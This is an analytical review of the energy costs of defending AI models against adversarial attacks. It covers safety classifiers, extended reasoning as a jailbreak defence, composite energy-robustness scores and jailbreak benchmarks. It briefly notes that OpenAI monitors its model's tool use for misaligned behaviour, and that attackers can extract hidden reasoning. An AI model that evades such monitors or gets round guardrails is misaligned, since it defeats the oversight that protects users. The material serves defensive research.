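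Later classifiers need much less computation. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes a system that starts with a probe, a very small classifier that uses signals the main model has already computed. Only exchanges that the probe flags as suspicious go to a separate classifier. In Anthropic's tests, this combination was more robust than the separate classifier alone and used a hundredth of the compute. The two tend to make different mistakes, so one often catches what the other misses.

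*Exstill* reports that Anthropic estimates the overhead of its newer system at about 1% of compute on traffic to Claude Opus 4.0. The system refused 0.05% of harmless queries over a month of traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5. If energy use rose in line with these estimates, a service answering a billion prompts a day at 0.24 Wh each would use about 57,000 kWh more a day with the first version and 2,400 kWh more with the newer one.

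A guardrail's percentage overhead also depends on the size of the model it protects. A check that uses 0.01 Wh adds 1% to an answer that uses 1 Wh, but 10% to one that uses 0.1 Wh. An overhead of 1% on a large model like Opus could be several times higher on a small one, unless the check also uses less energy on the smaller model, as a probe might.

*Exstill* reports that OpenAI monitors all tool-using work by its Astra model for signs of misaligned behaviour, and that OpenAI describes the compute required as significant without giving a number. This monitoring mainly guards against the model's own conduct rather than against attackers, but it uses energy in the same way as a guardrail. OpenAI also has a separate safety model that reasons about content, and it uses smaller classifiers to choose what that model should examine. It sometimes runs the safety model in the background, which spares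 users the wait but doesn't save energy.

### Longer reasoning as a defence

Developers can also give a reasoning model more time to reason before it answers. Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025), in *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, tested this at OpenAI with two early reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini. They did no adversarial training for the tasks and gave the models no information about the type of attack. The success rate of many attacks fell towards zero as the models reasoned for longer. Important exceptions included some settings where extra reasoning didn't help.

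The study measures compute rather than energy. When Luo and colleagues tested reasoning, energy per problem rose almost exactly in step with output length, so the increase in energy could be large. Unlike adversarial training, longer reasoning uses that extra energy on every query, including harmless ones.

*Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?* (Wu, Xiang and colleagues, 2025) confirmed the benefit on smaller open models, including DeepSeek R1 and Qwen3. The researchers also pointed out that the earlier study assumed attackers couldn't see the reasoning. When attackers could see it, more reasoning consistently made the models less robust. One likely reason is that longer reasoning has more places where harmful content can appear. If each 100 tokens of reasoning had a 1% chance of containing forbidden information, 1,000 tokens would have about a 10% chance and 5,000 tokens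 about 39%.

Hiding the reasoning doesn't fully solve this problem. Wu, Xiang and colleagues note that attackers can sometimes extract hidden reasoning, and that a model that calls tools while it reasons may act on bad reasoning before it gives its final answer. An operator who publishes the reasoning, or who runs such a model, could therefore use more energy and have a less secure system.

*Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) proposes that extra reasoning adds more robustness the closer an attacked input is to the model's training data. Adversarial training includes attacked inputs, so a model trained this way can still follow its safety instructions when given new ones. In experiments that included attacks on images, models that were already robust gained the most from extra compute. Less robust models also gained somewhat when the attacks were weaker, because the inputs stayed closer to ordinary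 training data.

If this is right, the two terms of the energy formula aren't independent. Adversarial training makes each later joule of reasoning more effective, so a developer who skips it to save 500 kWh may need more energy on every query for the same protection, or may not be able to reach that protection at all. A higher limit on reasoning also lets energy-latency attacks such as *OverThink* waste more energy. Before raising the limit, an operator should measure energy use on inputs from these attacks as well as the drop in successful jailbreaks.

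## Scores that combine energy and robustness

An operator who has measured the energy use and robustness of several defences still has to choose one. Researchers have proposed scores that combine the two measurements into a single number for ranking the defences. Most of these scores divide one measurement by the other, which works badly when the denominator is close to zero.

### The Robustness-Carbon Trade-off Index

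Three researchers at Southern Illinois University proposed the Robustness-Carbon Trade-off Index (RCTI) in *Towards Sustainable SecureML*. It compares a defended model with an undefended baseline:

ΔR = (P − P_base) ÷ P_base

ΔC = (C − C_base) ÷ C_base

RCTI = |ΔC ÷ ΔR|

ΔR is the relative change in accuracy under attack (P), and ΔC is the relative change in carbon emissions (C). Suppose a defence raises robust accuracy from 40% to 60% and emissions from 100 to 120 grams. ΔR is then 0.5 and ΔC is 0.2, so the RCTI is 0.2 / 0.5 = 0.4. A lower RCTI is better, and the researchers call a defence "eco-efficient" if its RCTI is below 1 and "eco-costly" if it is above 1.

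One advantage of using relative changes is that the carbon intensity cancels out of ΔC if both models run on the same grid, so the index is the same in joules as in grams. A measuring tool that misses a constant share of the energy also leaves the index unchanged.

The researchers borrowed the idea from economics, where the price elasticity of demand is the percentage change in the quantity people buy divided by the percentage change in price. They used point elasticity, which describes small changes around one point on a demand curve, but the changes in their experiment were very large. They trained two networks on MNIST, a collection of small images of handwritten digits, one in the ordinary way and one with adversarial training, then attacked both with FGSM, the single-step gradient attack. The table gives their results, along with the gain in percentage points.

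| ε | Baseline accuracy | Robust model's accuracy | Gain in points | Extra emissions | RCTI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 83.70% | 95.06% | 11.4 | 43% | 3.158 |
| 0.2 | 30.31% | 91.74% | 61.4 | 41% | 0.204 |
| 0.3 | 3.51% | 86.88% | 83.4 | 45% | 0.019 |
| 0.4 | 0.46% | 40.16% | 39.7 | 47% | 0.005 |
| 0.5 | 0.31% | 13.83% | 13.5 | 45% | 0.010 |

At an ε of 0.3, the robust model classifies 86.88% of the images correctly. ΔR is (86.88 − 3.51) ÷ 3.51, or 23.8, and the RCTI is 0.45 ÷ 23.8, or 0.019. At an ε of 0.5, the robust model classifies only 13.83% correctly, not much better than guessing among ten digits, but its RCTI is 0.010, almost twice as good. This is because the baseline's accuracy falls to 0.31%, so 13.83% counts as a 44-fold improvement. The RCTI is best at an ε of 0.4, where the robust model misclassifies six in ten images.

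The extra emissions hardly change from row to row, so nearly all the variation in the index comes from the baseline's accuracy. The RCTI falls mostly because the undefended network fails so quickly, although the researchers interpret the fall as encouraging news about the environmental impact of robustness. Dividing the extra emissions by the gain in percentage points orders the rows more sensibly. By this measure, each point adds 0.5% to emissions at an ε of 0.3 and 3.4% at 0.5.

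Results from different laboratories are hard to compare for the same reason. If another team's undefended network had kept 35.1% accuracy instead of 3.51% at an ε of 0.3, the same robust model with the same extra emissions would have had an RCTI of 0.30, about 16 times worse. A company could improve its score by picking a weak baseline, or a value of ε at which the baseline fails completely.

The index is undefined when the baseline model's accuracy under attack is zero. Under a PGD attack with an ε of 0.4, the baseline model's accuracy was 0% and the robust model's was 2%. The researchers recorded both ΔR and the RCTI as infinite and classified the model as "eco-critical", their worst category. But dividing a finite ΔC by an infinite ΔR would give zero, which is in their best category. At an ε of 0.5, both models had 0% accuracy, so ΔR is zero divided by zero.

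The absolute value causes a different problem because it hides the direction of each change. A defence that doubles robust accuracy has an RCTI of 0.4 whether it raises emissions by 40% or cuts them by 40%, although the cut is plainly better. On unattacked images, the researchers' robust model was slightly less accurate than the baseline and, by their calculation, emitted 16% less. Its RCTI was 14.7, and they labelled it "eco-costly".

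### What the emissions figures seem to cover

An FGSM attack takes the same amount of computation at any ε, because ε only sets the size of the final step. In the experiment, though, the baseline's running time rose from 25.6 seconds at an ε of 0.1 to 42.0, 58.3, 75.0 and 91.7 seconds at the higher values, an increase of about 16.5 seconds each time. The robust model's times also rose in fairly even steps, of 23 to 26 seconds.

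The most likely explanation is that the timer was never reset, so each figure includes all the earlier ones. This is an inference from the table, but the researchers write that larger perturbations need more energy. If the figures are running totals, subtracting each from the next gives the emissions for each value of ε, and the robust model's extra emissions then range from 37% to 56% instead of 41% to 47%. That wouldn't change the order of the scores much, but it would remove the evidence that emissions rise with ε.

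The measurements may also leave out training, where adversarial training uses most of its extra energy. The baseline's emissions rise with ε even though its training included no attacked images. With no attack, the run lasted 2.8 seconds and used 0.036 Wh on an ordinary processor, which is plausible for classifying the test images but very little for training a network. In a later experiment on similar hardware, the same researchers used 5.5 Wh to train a baseline for the same task, about 150 times as much. The RCTI values therefore probably reflect the energy used to attack and test the models.

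The published energy figures also contain a mistake. For the robust model under FGSM, the total energy column repeats the figures for memory alone, so the model appears to use about a seventh of the baseline's energy at an ε of 0.1. Adding the processor's energy brings the total to 1.4 times the baseline's, which agrees with the published emissions.

### Putting a price on robustness

The later experiment comes from Hasan, Shahid and Imteaj, in *Evaluating Sustainability and Social Costs of Adversarial Training in Machine Learning*, which adds money to the index. The social cost of carbon is an estimate of the long-term economic damage from emitting a tonne of carbon dioxide. They use $340 per tonne, based on a discount rate of 1.5%, the rate at which damage counts for less the further in the future it occurs. Their new score is the Cost per Unit of Robustness Change (CRC):

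CRC = (C − C_base) ÷ (P − P_base) × social cost of carbon

This formula uses absolute differences, so a weak baseline no longer inflates the result. A buyer could use it to see the climate damage, in dollars, for each unit of added accuracy.

Hasan and colleagues trained ten networks on MNIST with values of ε from 0.01 to 0.9. Each took between 17.7 and 18.2 Wh to train, about 3.2 or 3.3 times the baseline's 5.5 Wh. Training energy therefore barely changes with ε, as expected, since FGSM does the same amount of computation at any ε. However, they state in the text that training energy rises with ε.

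The training-phase scores are much less stable than the energy measurements. They use accuracies of about 99% for every network, including the undefended one, so the test images must have been unattacked. The "robustness change" is therefore a tiny difference in accuracy on those images.

| Network | Accuracy | Difference from baseline, in images per 10,000 | RCTI | CRC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 99.16% | | | |
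| Trained at ε = 0.1 | 99.28% | +12 | 1,808 | 0.61 |
| Trained at ε = 0.2 | 99.18% | +2 | 10,846 | 3.69 |
| Trained at ε = 0.3 | 99.10% | −6 | −3,719 | −1.26 |
| Trained at ε = 0.8 | 98.77% | −39 | −556 | −0.19 |

The RCTI, now without its absolute value, runs from about −3,700 to +10,800 because the results of the networks trained at 0.2 and 0.3 differ by eight images in 10,000. At 99% accuracy, chance alone would typically change a result by about nine images, so training the same network again could easily reverse the RCTI's sign.

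The CRC column doesn't follow the formula either. Every entry equals the RCTI multiplied by $0.00034, the price per gram at $340 per tonne. The RCTI is a ratio of two percentages, so multiplying it by a price per gram doesn't give a cost in dollars.

The emissions that Hasan and colleagues list in grams are also almost certainly in kilograms. They give 0.0016 grams for the baseline's 0.0055 kWh, which would mean a grid that emits 0.29 grams per kilowatt-hour, but most real grids emit tens or hundreds of grams. CodeCarbon, the tool they used, reports in kilograms, and 0.29 kilograms per kilowatt-hour is an ordinary figure. The unit cancels out of the RCTI but would change a correctly calculated CRC by a factor of 1,000.

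In the attack phase, they tested all the networks with FGSM at an ε of 0.49. They recommend the network trained at an ε of 0.9 over the one trained at 0.8 because its CRC is lower. The two had similar accuracies, 72.9% and 71.7%, so the difference in CRC comes almost entirely from energy, 0.032 Wh against 0.056 Wh, a gap of 87 joules on a shared cloud machine. Attack-phase energy varies from 0.032 to 0.084 Wh across the ten networks without any pattern, though networks of the same design should do about the same work. Much of this variation is probably measurement noise.

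Choosing the network with the lowest CRC would also give a poor defence. The network trained at an ε of 0.3 ranks first of the ten, with 47.5% accuracy under attack, while the most robust network, trained at 0.5, ranks eighth, with 90.3%. The networks trained at 0.3 and 0.9 both apparently emitted about 41% less than the baseline, but the one trained at 0.3 ranks higher because it gained less robustness. Dividing a saving by a smaller gain gives a more negative number, which counts as a better score. For a given energy saving, the score therefore improves as the defence becomes less effective.

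A better calculation combines the training emissions with the accuracy under attack. Training at an ε of 0.5 used 12.3 Wh more than the baseline and raised accuracy under attack from 27.9% to 90.3%, or about 0.2 Wh for each percentage point gained. If the emissions are in kilograms, the extra climate damage totals about a tenth of a cent. The CRC, as its formula defines it, could be quite informative if researchers applied it this way to a larger model and a stronger attack.

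### Detection per kilowatt-hour

K C, Zamil and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Eco-Friendly Cybersecurity*, put performance on top of the fraction and energy underneath:

Eco-Efficiency Index = F1 ÷ (energy in kWh + eps)

They compared five models that look for malicious activity in records of network traffic. F1 is a score from 0 to 1 that combines precision, the share of alarms that are real, with recall, the share of real problems that the model catches. The small constant eps prevents division by zero.

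The evaluation included no adversarial attacks on the models, so the index measures a security tool's efficiency, not its adversarial robustness. An attacker who disguised malicious traffic could lower the F1 score without changing the energy use. One could instead use an F1 score measured under attack, but the fraction itself would still have a weakness.

The weakness of the index is that a model can score well by doing almost no computation. If half the records are malicious, a rule that flags every record has a precision of 0.5, a recall of 1 and an F1 of 0.67. It uses very little energy, so its index would be huge. Similarly, the Isolation Forest model in the experiment classified only 22% of the records correctly but had a high index, which K C and colleagues describe as mainly "an artifact of minimal energy use".

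None of the models was much better than guessing at telling malicious traffic from ordinary traffic. Their ROC-AUC scores, which measure how well a model ranks malicious records above harmless ones, were between 0.45 and 0.52, and guessing gives 0.5. Small differences in F1 between such models mean little, whether or not they are divided by energy.

The energy figures also look wrong. Isolation Forest supposedly used 1.34 × 10⁻⁹ kWh, about 5 millijoules, and emitted 0.0049 grams, which implies a grid nearly 10,000 times as carbon-intensive as the German one in Kocher and colleagues' tests. The choice of eps also matters at energies this small. An eps of a billionth of a kilowatt-hour would be 37 times the energy recorded for the model that used the least, and the index would depend more on eps than on the measured energy.

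### Time to train and time to break

A score can also include the attacker's effort. In *A Training Rate and Survival Heuristic for Inference and Robustness Evaluation (TRASHFIRE)*, Meyers, Saleh Sedghpour and colleagues (2024) use survival analysis, the statistics of how long it takes for an event to happen, such as a patient's death or a machine part's failure. Here the event is the model's first wrong answer under attack.

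The survival function S(t) is the probability that the attack hasn't succeeded by time t. The expected survival time E[T] is the area under that curve. If the attack is equally likely to succeed at every moment, at an average rate of four successes a second, the expected survival time is a quarter of a second. To predict it for untested settings, Meyers and colleagues mainly use accelerated failure time models:

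S(t) = S₀(t ÷ φ), where φ = exp(θ₁x₁ + θ₂x₂ + …)

S₀ is a baseline survival curve, the x values describe the model and the attack (the number of layers, say, or ε), and the θ values are weights fitted to the test results. If adding layers makes φ twice as large, attacks take twice as long. The score, named TRASH, is then:

TRASH = training time per image ÷ expected survival time per image

Suppose a developer trains a network on 50,000 images in an hour, or 0.072 seconds per image, and an attacker needs 0.01 seconds to alter an image so that the network fails. The score is the training time per image divided by the attack time, or 7.2. Meyers and colleagues consider a model broken when the score is far above 1, because attacking it then takes less time than improving it. They take the idea from cryptography, where a cipher counts as broken if an attacker can crack it in a feasible time.

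The experiments covered ResNet image classifiers with 18 to 152 layers and several simple defences. Deeper networks survived slightly longer, but mainly because each pass through them takes more time, which slows the attack. The score is meant to discourage waste, yet a developer could lengthen the survival time by adding useless computation to every answer. The model would then use more energy per query without being any harder to fool.

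If the developer and the attacker use the same machine at the same power, TRASH is also the ratio of the developer's energy use to the attacker's, because multiplying both times by that power converts them to joules without changing their ratio. The score therefore doesn't show how many joules either of them uses. A network trained on a 70 W chip scores the same as one trained on a 300 W chip if the times match.

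Comparing one training image with one attacked image is also hard to relate to a real decision. A developer trains a network once and may use it billions of times, while an attacker may need only one success. Adversarial training that takes eight times as long improves the score only if it makes attacks take more than eight times as long, even when the extra training energy is very small compared with the energy the network will use in service.

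The same group accounted for money and energy in *A Cost-Aware Approach to Adversarial Robustness in Neural Networks* (2024). The paper multiplies the time taken by training, inference and attack by a machine's hourly rent to get the cost, or by its power draw to get the energy. Meyers and colleagues rented three types of Nvidia GPU on a budget of $1,000 and measured their power with Kepler, a cloud tool whose figures another study found unsatisfactory. They concluded that more powerful GPUs shorten training, but that cost and power rise far more than accuracy, which improves only slightly.

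They also report that networks trained on the L4, a GPU sold for inference, were more robust than those trained on GPUs sold for training. The hardware may not be the reason, since they used the L4 to test a defence that reduces detail in the images. They mainly used the FGSM attack because it causes many failures quickly. A defence that stops FGSM but not PGD would appear to survive much longer than it should.

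Researchers have extended both ideas to language models. *Time-To-Inconsistency* (2025) fits the same kinds of survival curve to conversations and measures time in turns, so a long turn counts the same as a short one. Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues point out that reporting attack success rate for a fixed number of queries treats all attacks as if they needed equal computation, when the amount can differ by orders of magnitude. They measure an attack's effort in total FLOPs, which is closer to energy. Counting the defence's FLOPs as well would let readers compare the computation each side uses.

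### Separate columns, and what happens when they merge

In *SoK*, a review of guardrails for language models, Wang, Ji and colleagues (2025) present a Security-Efficiency-Utility framework that reports five measures separately. The two security measures are the attack success rate and the share of attacks that the guardrail fails to flag. These differ because the main model can refuse an attack that gets past the guardrail. The two efficiency measures are the extra delay and the extra GPU memory. The utility measure is the share of harmless prompts that the guardrail wrongly blocks.

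None of the columns measures energy, and a guardrail can do well on delay and memory while using a lot of energy. SmoothLLM, which answers several altered copies of a prompt, scored well on both, with 0.82 out of 1 for delay and 0.99 for memory. On another system, Zhang, Chen and colleagues measured a sixfold increase in energy from the same defence. The results most likely differ because the copies share one set of weights in memory and can run side by side.

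*HE-Guardrail* (Min, Lee and colleagues, 2026) uses the framework to evaluate guardrails that work on encrypted prompts, which the server can process but not read. Computing on encrypted data takes far more work than on ordinary data, so energy would be especially informative here, but the paper reports memory and delay instead. Some of the guardrails run alongside the main model to limit the delay.

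Wang and colleagues also combine their five columns into one score, which is a good test of how a weighted sum works in practice. They rescale each column so that the best guardrail gets 1 and the worst gets 0, then average the five values equally. The table shows some of the results for a Llama model with 8 billion parameters under nine kinds of attack.

| Guardrail | Average ASR | Attacks the guardrail missed | Composite rank, out of 13 |
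|---|---|---|---|
| None | 23.7% | | |
| Prompt Guard | 16.3% | 59.7% | 1 |
| Llama Guard, checking answers | 22.5% | 22.5% | 2 |
| Perplexity filter | 23.9% | 95.8% | 9 |
| SmoothLLM | 30.3% | 49.0% | 12 |
| GuardReasoner, checking prompts | 13.5% | 28.0% | 13 |

GuardReasoner, which generates written reasoning before its verdict, has the lowest average ASR but ranks last because it is slow and needs a lot of memory. The perplexity filter ranks four places higher, even though the average ASR with the filter is no lower than with no guardrail. It gets most of its points for being quick and for rarely blocking harmless prompts, but it blocks hardly any prompts of any kind.

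The ranking depends on the weights. Suppose ASR counts for 60% of the score and each of the other columns for 10%. GuardReasoner then rises from last to seventh, Llama Guard falls from second to ninth, and a guardrail called SelfDefend replaces Prompt Guard in first place, based on the rounded figures that Wang and colleagues publish. Equal weighting is also a judgment, namely that two measures of efficiency matter as much as two measures of security.

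The average over nine attacks also hides large differences between them. GuardReasoner's average ASR is 13.5%, but its ASR is 92% against X-Teaming, an attack carried out over several turns of conversation. An attacker who knew this would use only X-Teaming, against which even the best of the 13 guardrails had an ASR of 64%.

### Five ways to combine the numbers

Four hypothetical image classifiers show how the choice of formula affects the result.

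| Classifier | Energy per query | Robust accuracy | Energy per robust answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 J | 10% | 10 J |
| B | 5 J | 40% | 12.5 J |
| C | 8 J | 70% | 11.4 J |
| D | 9 J | 60% | 15 J |

A ranks first on energy per robust answer, using 10 J for each answer that withstands the attack compared with C's 11.4 J, even though it gives the wrong answer to nine in ten attacked images. This ratio would be a fair measure if wrong answers did no harm and the user could spot them and try again. Those conditions may hold for a program that guesses passwords, but not for a security camera that fails to detect an intruder.

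If each column is rescaled to run from 0 to 1, as in the composite score for guardrails, A has the highest weighted sum when energy has more than about 53% of the weight, and C has the highest otherwise. B never scores highest, whatever the weights, because it lies below the straight line between A and C on a graph of robustness against energy. B could still be the right choice for someone with a limit of 6 J per query.

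Rescaling also makes the result depend on which systems are compared. If energy has 52% of the weight, C ranks first. Removing D, which is worse than C on both measures, changes the energy scale enough that A ranks first instead.

The third method sets a minimum robust accuracy and selects the classifier that meets it with the least energy. With a minimum of 50% it selects C, and with 30% it selects B. This suits an operator with a firm security requirement, such as a limit on how often a model may help with weapons. But the result depends on the attack used. If a stronger attack cuts C's robust accuracy to 45%, C no longer meets the 50% minimum, and the method gives no credit for coming close.

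The fourth method is to set a maximum energy and choose the most robust model within that limit, which suits battery-powered devices. The camera at the remote fence has 36,000 J to examine 40,320 images in the two weeks between the owner's visits, so it can use at most 0.89 J per image. This rules out the five-network vote, which uses 2.5 J per image. The adversarially trained network uses 0.5 J, so the owner could use some of the remaining 0.39 J to run a larger version.

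Limiting resources also makes an experiment easier to interpret. *PAFS* (2026) proposes a defence for spiking networks (networks that compute only when signals arrive) and compares it with an alternative of matched capacity, so the added robustness can't simply come from a larger correction module. It lists the measured resource use of inference and the gain in robustness in separate columns. The same comparison at matched energy would show whether a defence is a better use of energy than enlarging the model.

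The fifth method, the Pareto front, keeps A, B and C and rejects D. It needs no weights or limits, and adding a bad system never changes the result. It also works with any measure of robustness, including one that covers a range of ε, such as the adversarial hypervolume. But it doesn't rank the systems that remain, so a buyer needs another way to choose one.

### When a single number is worth having

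With many measures, the Pareto front may rule out few of the buyer's options. Across the five columns that Wang and colleagues report, 12 of the 13 guardrails are on the front. The exception is GradSafe, which Prompt Guard beats in every column. The perplexity filter is on the front because it blocks the fewest harmless prompts, and SmoothLLM is on it even though its ASR is higher than that of no defence. Keeping only average ASR and delay reduces the front to six guardrails.

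A buyer comparing dozens of products has good reason to want a single score. A public body inviting bids may need to publish its selection rule in advance and apply it equally to every supplier. A five-column table lets officials favour the supplier they already preferred. Most people who choose a guardrail aren't specialists, and they may ignore energy if considering it requires reading a graph.

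The most defensible single score is a sum with prices for weights, so that everything is in the same unit:

Expected cost per query = electricity price × E + p × (1 − R) × L

E is the energy per query, p is the share of queries that are attacks, R is robust accuracy and L is the loss from one successful attack. Suppose electricity costs $0.15 per kWh and one query in 10,000 is an attack. C uses 7 J more per query than A, which adds about $0.0000003 to the cost of each query, but it stops six more of every ten attacks. C is therefore the better choice if a successful attack costs more than about half a cent.

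For a company on mains electricity, the loss from a security failure will nearly always be larger than that, so choosing A because of its ratio would be a mistake. The answer could change if nearly all the queries were harmless, or if each joule came from a battery that someone had to replace by hand. Some losses, such as the harm from helping someone with a weapon, have no agreed price. For those, requiring a minimum robustness is more sensible than calculating a sum.

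Unlike equal weights, prices are open to argument. A hospital and a games company can each use their own values of p and L in the formula and get different rankings from the same measurements, if the supplier publishes E and R separately.

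## Existing benchmarks, standards and laws

Suppliers can measure and publish a model's energy use and robustness separately using established methods. But as of late 2026, none of the main benchmarks measures both, and the EU AI Act requires developers to document both only for the most powerful general-purpose models.

### What the energy benchmarks count

MLCommons, an industry consortium, runs the MLPerf tests, which measure how fast computers train and run models. MLPerf Power adds an energy measurement to some of them. Tschand, Raghunath Rajan and colleagues (2024) set out its rules in *MLPerf Power* and analyse 1,841 results from 60 systems. Submitters run a standard task, such as classifying photographs, and measure the power the whole machine draws while it works. If the task takes less than 60 seconds, they repeat it until 60 seconds have passed. Inference tests on servers need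 an approved external power meter, while tests on large training clusters can use the clusters' own sensors.

Most inference tests are scored in samples per joule. One data-centre system used 8.7 millijoules per photograph, or about 115 photographs per joule. Because the score is the inverse of energy per sample, a defence that adds 25% to the energy per query lowers the score by 20%.

The rules leave out power usage effectiveness because it describes the building rather than the computer and MLCommons can't easily verify it. This slightly favours some liquid-cooled machines. An air-cooled server's fans count towards its power, but these machines rely on cooling equipment elsewhere in the building, whose power is hard to attribute to one job.

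MLPerf also sets accuracy targets, so submitters can't save energy by using an inaccurate model. These targets apply only to ordinary inputs. A submitter could therefore use a compressed model that is much easier to attack than the original without getting a worse score.

MLPerf Tiny covers devices such as sensors that listen for a spoken command. The device signals the start and end of each inference, and the tester measures the energy used in between. Tschand and colleagues note that such devices are often active less than 5% of the time, so standby can matter more than inference. For example, a sensor might draw 10 milliwatts for a tenth of a second, then 0.2 milliwatts for the 9.9 seconds before its next reading. It would use 1 millijoule for inference and about 2 in standby. A defence that doubled this sensor's inference energy would double the benchmark figure but shorten the battery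 life by only about a quarter.

Few companies submit energy results. The MLPerf Inference round of September 2025 received two power submissions, according to insideHPC's *MLCommons Releases MLPerf Inference v5.1 Benchmark Results* (2025).

Power figures do appear in a newer test, MLPerf Endpoints, which gives AI agents coding and office tasks and checks that they complete them correctly. MLCommons (2026) plots the results as a Pareto curve, for example of total speed against speed per user. It draws the curve in steps between measured points because a smooth line could suggest performance that nobody has measured. Koparkar (2026), in *NVIDIA Sweeps MLPerf Training and Endpoints as Vera Rubin Debuts*, reports that Nvidia's newest system produced 41,414 tokens a second at 100.89 kW, while its predecessor produced 2,210 at 60 kW. The newer system therefore used about 2.4 J per token and its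 predecessor about 27 J. The newer system's result is provisional, and neither test included attempts to waste the agents' energy.

*The ML.ENERGY Benchmark* measures inference under realistic service conditions, with many requests arriving together. It reads GPU power through software, so people can run it on rented machines that they can't connect to a meter, but it misses the energy used by any defence running on the host processor. Tschand and colleagues call it a myth that measuring one component is enough. *TokenPowerBench*, by Niu, Zhang and colleagues, is another tool for measuring language models, and it lets the tester choose the prompts. A tester could presumably supply attack prompts, but the tool was designed to study power use.

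The AI Energy Score, a project led by Hugging Face and Salesforce, resembles a consumer label. It measures the GPU energy a model uses for 1,000 ordinary queries in a given task, such as summarising text, and awards one to five stars. Ratings are relative to other models that do the same task, so a model's rating can fall when more efficient models appear.

The Green Software Foundation's Software Carbon Intensity (SCI) specification, which it has extended to AI, is a formula rather than a test:

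SCI = (E × I + M) ÷ R

E is energy, I is carbon intensity, M is the share of emissions from making the hardware, and R is a unit of work, such as a query or a token. M is useful for comparing defences, because a guardrail that needs its own GPU adds manufacturing emissions as well as electricity. The formula does not specify which inputs to measure, so one company could apply it to ordinary traffic and another to traffic full of attacks.

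### What the robustness benchmarks record

RobustBench lists each image classifier's robust accuracy, its design, and whether its developers used extra training data. The last two affect energy use, but RobustBench has no column for computation or joules.

HarmBench (2024) is a similar benchmark for language models. It tested 33 models and defences against 18 attack methods, using 510 kinds of harmful request. It capped the models' answers at 512 tokens, because changing the limit can change the attack success rate considerably. This limit makes the success rates comparable, but it would also hide an attack that makes a model write 10,000 tokens.

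*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) presents a newer ranking. The research organisation FAR.AI tested four leading models to find how much an attacker would have to spend to jailbreak each one reliably into helping with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. This is more informative than a success rate for a fixed number of attempts, but the ranking doesn't include what the developer spends on defence.

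MLCommons has its own jailbreak benchmark, part of a family of safety tests called AILuminate. Goel, Parrish and colleagues (2025), in *AILuminate Security*, start with 1,200 prompts on 12 kinds of hazard and rewrite each one using a range of jailbreak tactics. Another model judges whether the answers are safe. The main result is the difference between two rates:

Resilience Gap = share of safe answers without jailbreaks − share of safe answers with jailbreaks

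Across 39 text models, the share of safe answers fell from 79.9% to 60.1% under attack. Every model did worse, and 35 dropped by at least one grade on a five-grade scale.

The judge was not very accurate. On a separate set of attacked prompts, it passed 17.1% of the harmful answers and flagged 29.7% of the harmless ones. If its error rates were the same in the benchmark, about 19% of answers under attack would be unsafe, rather than the measured 40%. It flagged only 20% of all answers to prompts without jailbreaks, so it must wrongly flag a smaller share of harmless answers there. Some of the rise from 20% to 40% may therefore come from the judge's errors rather than the jailbreaks. Goel and colleagues acknowledge that this accuracy would be unacceptable in a finished benchmark, but found the judge consistent enough to grade models against a reference system.

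The grades are relative, so they are easy to misread. On the scale in MLCommons' *Jailbreak T2T Benchmark v0.5*, a model can give unsafe answers to as many as 23% of the prompts and still earn a "Good".

Goel and colleagues also list the records an auditor should have, including the processor, GPU type, memory and a time-stamped log of prompts and answers. The list does not include energy use, so an auditor could estimate it only roughly, from the running time and the GPU's rated power.

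Version 0.5 of the benchmark is a draft release, according to MLCommons. Goel and colleagues planned version 1.0 for early 2026.

| Benchmark | Energy | Attacks | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLPerf Power | Whole machine | None | No |
| MLPerf Tiny | Whole device, during inference | None | No |
| MLPerf Endpoints | Operating power, beside speed | None | No |
| ML.ENERGY | GPU, under realistic traffic | None | No |
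| AI Energy Score | GPU, for 1,000 queries | None | No |
| SCI for AI | Energy and hardware, as carbon | None | No |
| RobustBench | None | Small changes to images | No |
| HarmBench | None | Jailbreaks, by success rate | No |
| AI Security Leaderboard | Not part of the ranking | Jailbreaks, by cost to the attacker | No |
| AILuminate Jailbreak | None | Jailbreaks, by loss of safe answers | No |

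### One organisation, two separate results

MLCommons runs both power and jailbreak tests, but readers can't look up the same model in both. The jailbreak results don't include the models' names, because MLCommons removes them while a benchmark is in development.

The older AILuminate safety test, which uses harmful prompts without jailbreaks, names the models it tests. MLCommons' *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model* gives Llama 3.1 405B a grade of "Good", and Cyprus Mail (2025) reported that an MLPerf speed test uses a model of the same name. The shared name doesn't show that both tests measured the same system. An MLPerf result applies to a specific computer and its software, which may run the model at lower numerical precision. The safety grade applies to the chat service or copy of the model that MLCommons tested, possibly with different settings.

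The safety test includes a comparison of models with and without a guardrail. Mistral Large and the smaller Ministral 8B each received a "Fair" on their own and a "Good" with a guardrail that checked their outputs. If MLCommons had also measured the energy used in those four tests, it would have had a joint result on energy and safety for a real defence, although not one against jailbreaks.

### Standards

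Standards bodies also handle the two subjects separately. ISO/IEC 24029, the international series on the robustness of neural networks, so far consists of a 2021 technical report that surveys the methods and a 2023 standard on formal methods, the kind of mathematical proof behind robustness certificates. ISO/IEC TR 20226, published in 2025, covers the environmental sustainability of AI. Because it is a technical report, it sets no requirements that a company could be certified against.

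The European standards organisations CEN and CENELEC have been drafting one standard on accuracy and robustness and another on cybersecurity. Developers of high-risk systems could use them to show that they comply with the AI Act.

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops technical standards for the internet, has received two proposals that come closer to covering energy use and adversarial robustness together. Both are Internet-Drafts, working documents that anyone may submit and that expire after six months unless renewed.

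The first, *Research Directions on Energy-Aware Security Mechanisms* (Soares and Nobre, 2026), was published on 20 July. Soares and Nobre point out that researchers studying energy-saving networks usually treat security as a matter of protecting the energy controls, and rarely ask how much energy the security itself uses. As an example, they measured two routers running virtual private networks (VPNs), which encrypt traffic. They calculated the energy used per megabyte of data delivered, in millijoules, and compared it with the figure for the same equipment running no VPN. They call the difference the Net Energy Cost.

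For example, if a router used 60 millijoules per megabyte without a VPN and 90 with one, the Net Energy Cost would be 30. Soares and Nobre also describe the metric as the energy used beyond "idle operation", which would give a larger number because forwarding unencrypted traffic takes energy too. A standard would have to specify one baseline. They also warn that a low Net Energy Cost isn't a reason to prefer a protocol with weaker protection, and that nobody should turn off a VPN just to save energy. An earlier presentation of the work on the IETF website likewise recommends combining energy metrics with others.

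The draft doesn't discuss machine learning, but its method would work for a guardrail. One weakness is that the method divides energy by the data delivered, so blocking many harmless prompts would raise the energy per answer even if the guardrail itself used very little.

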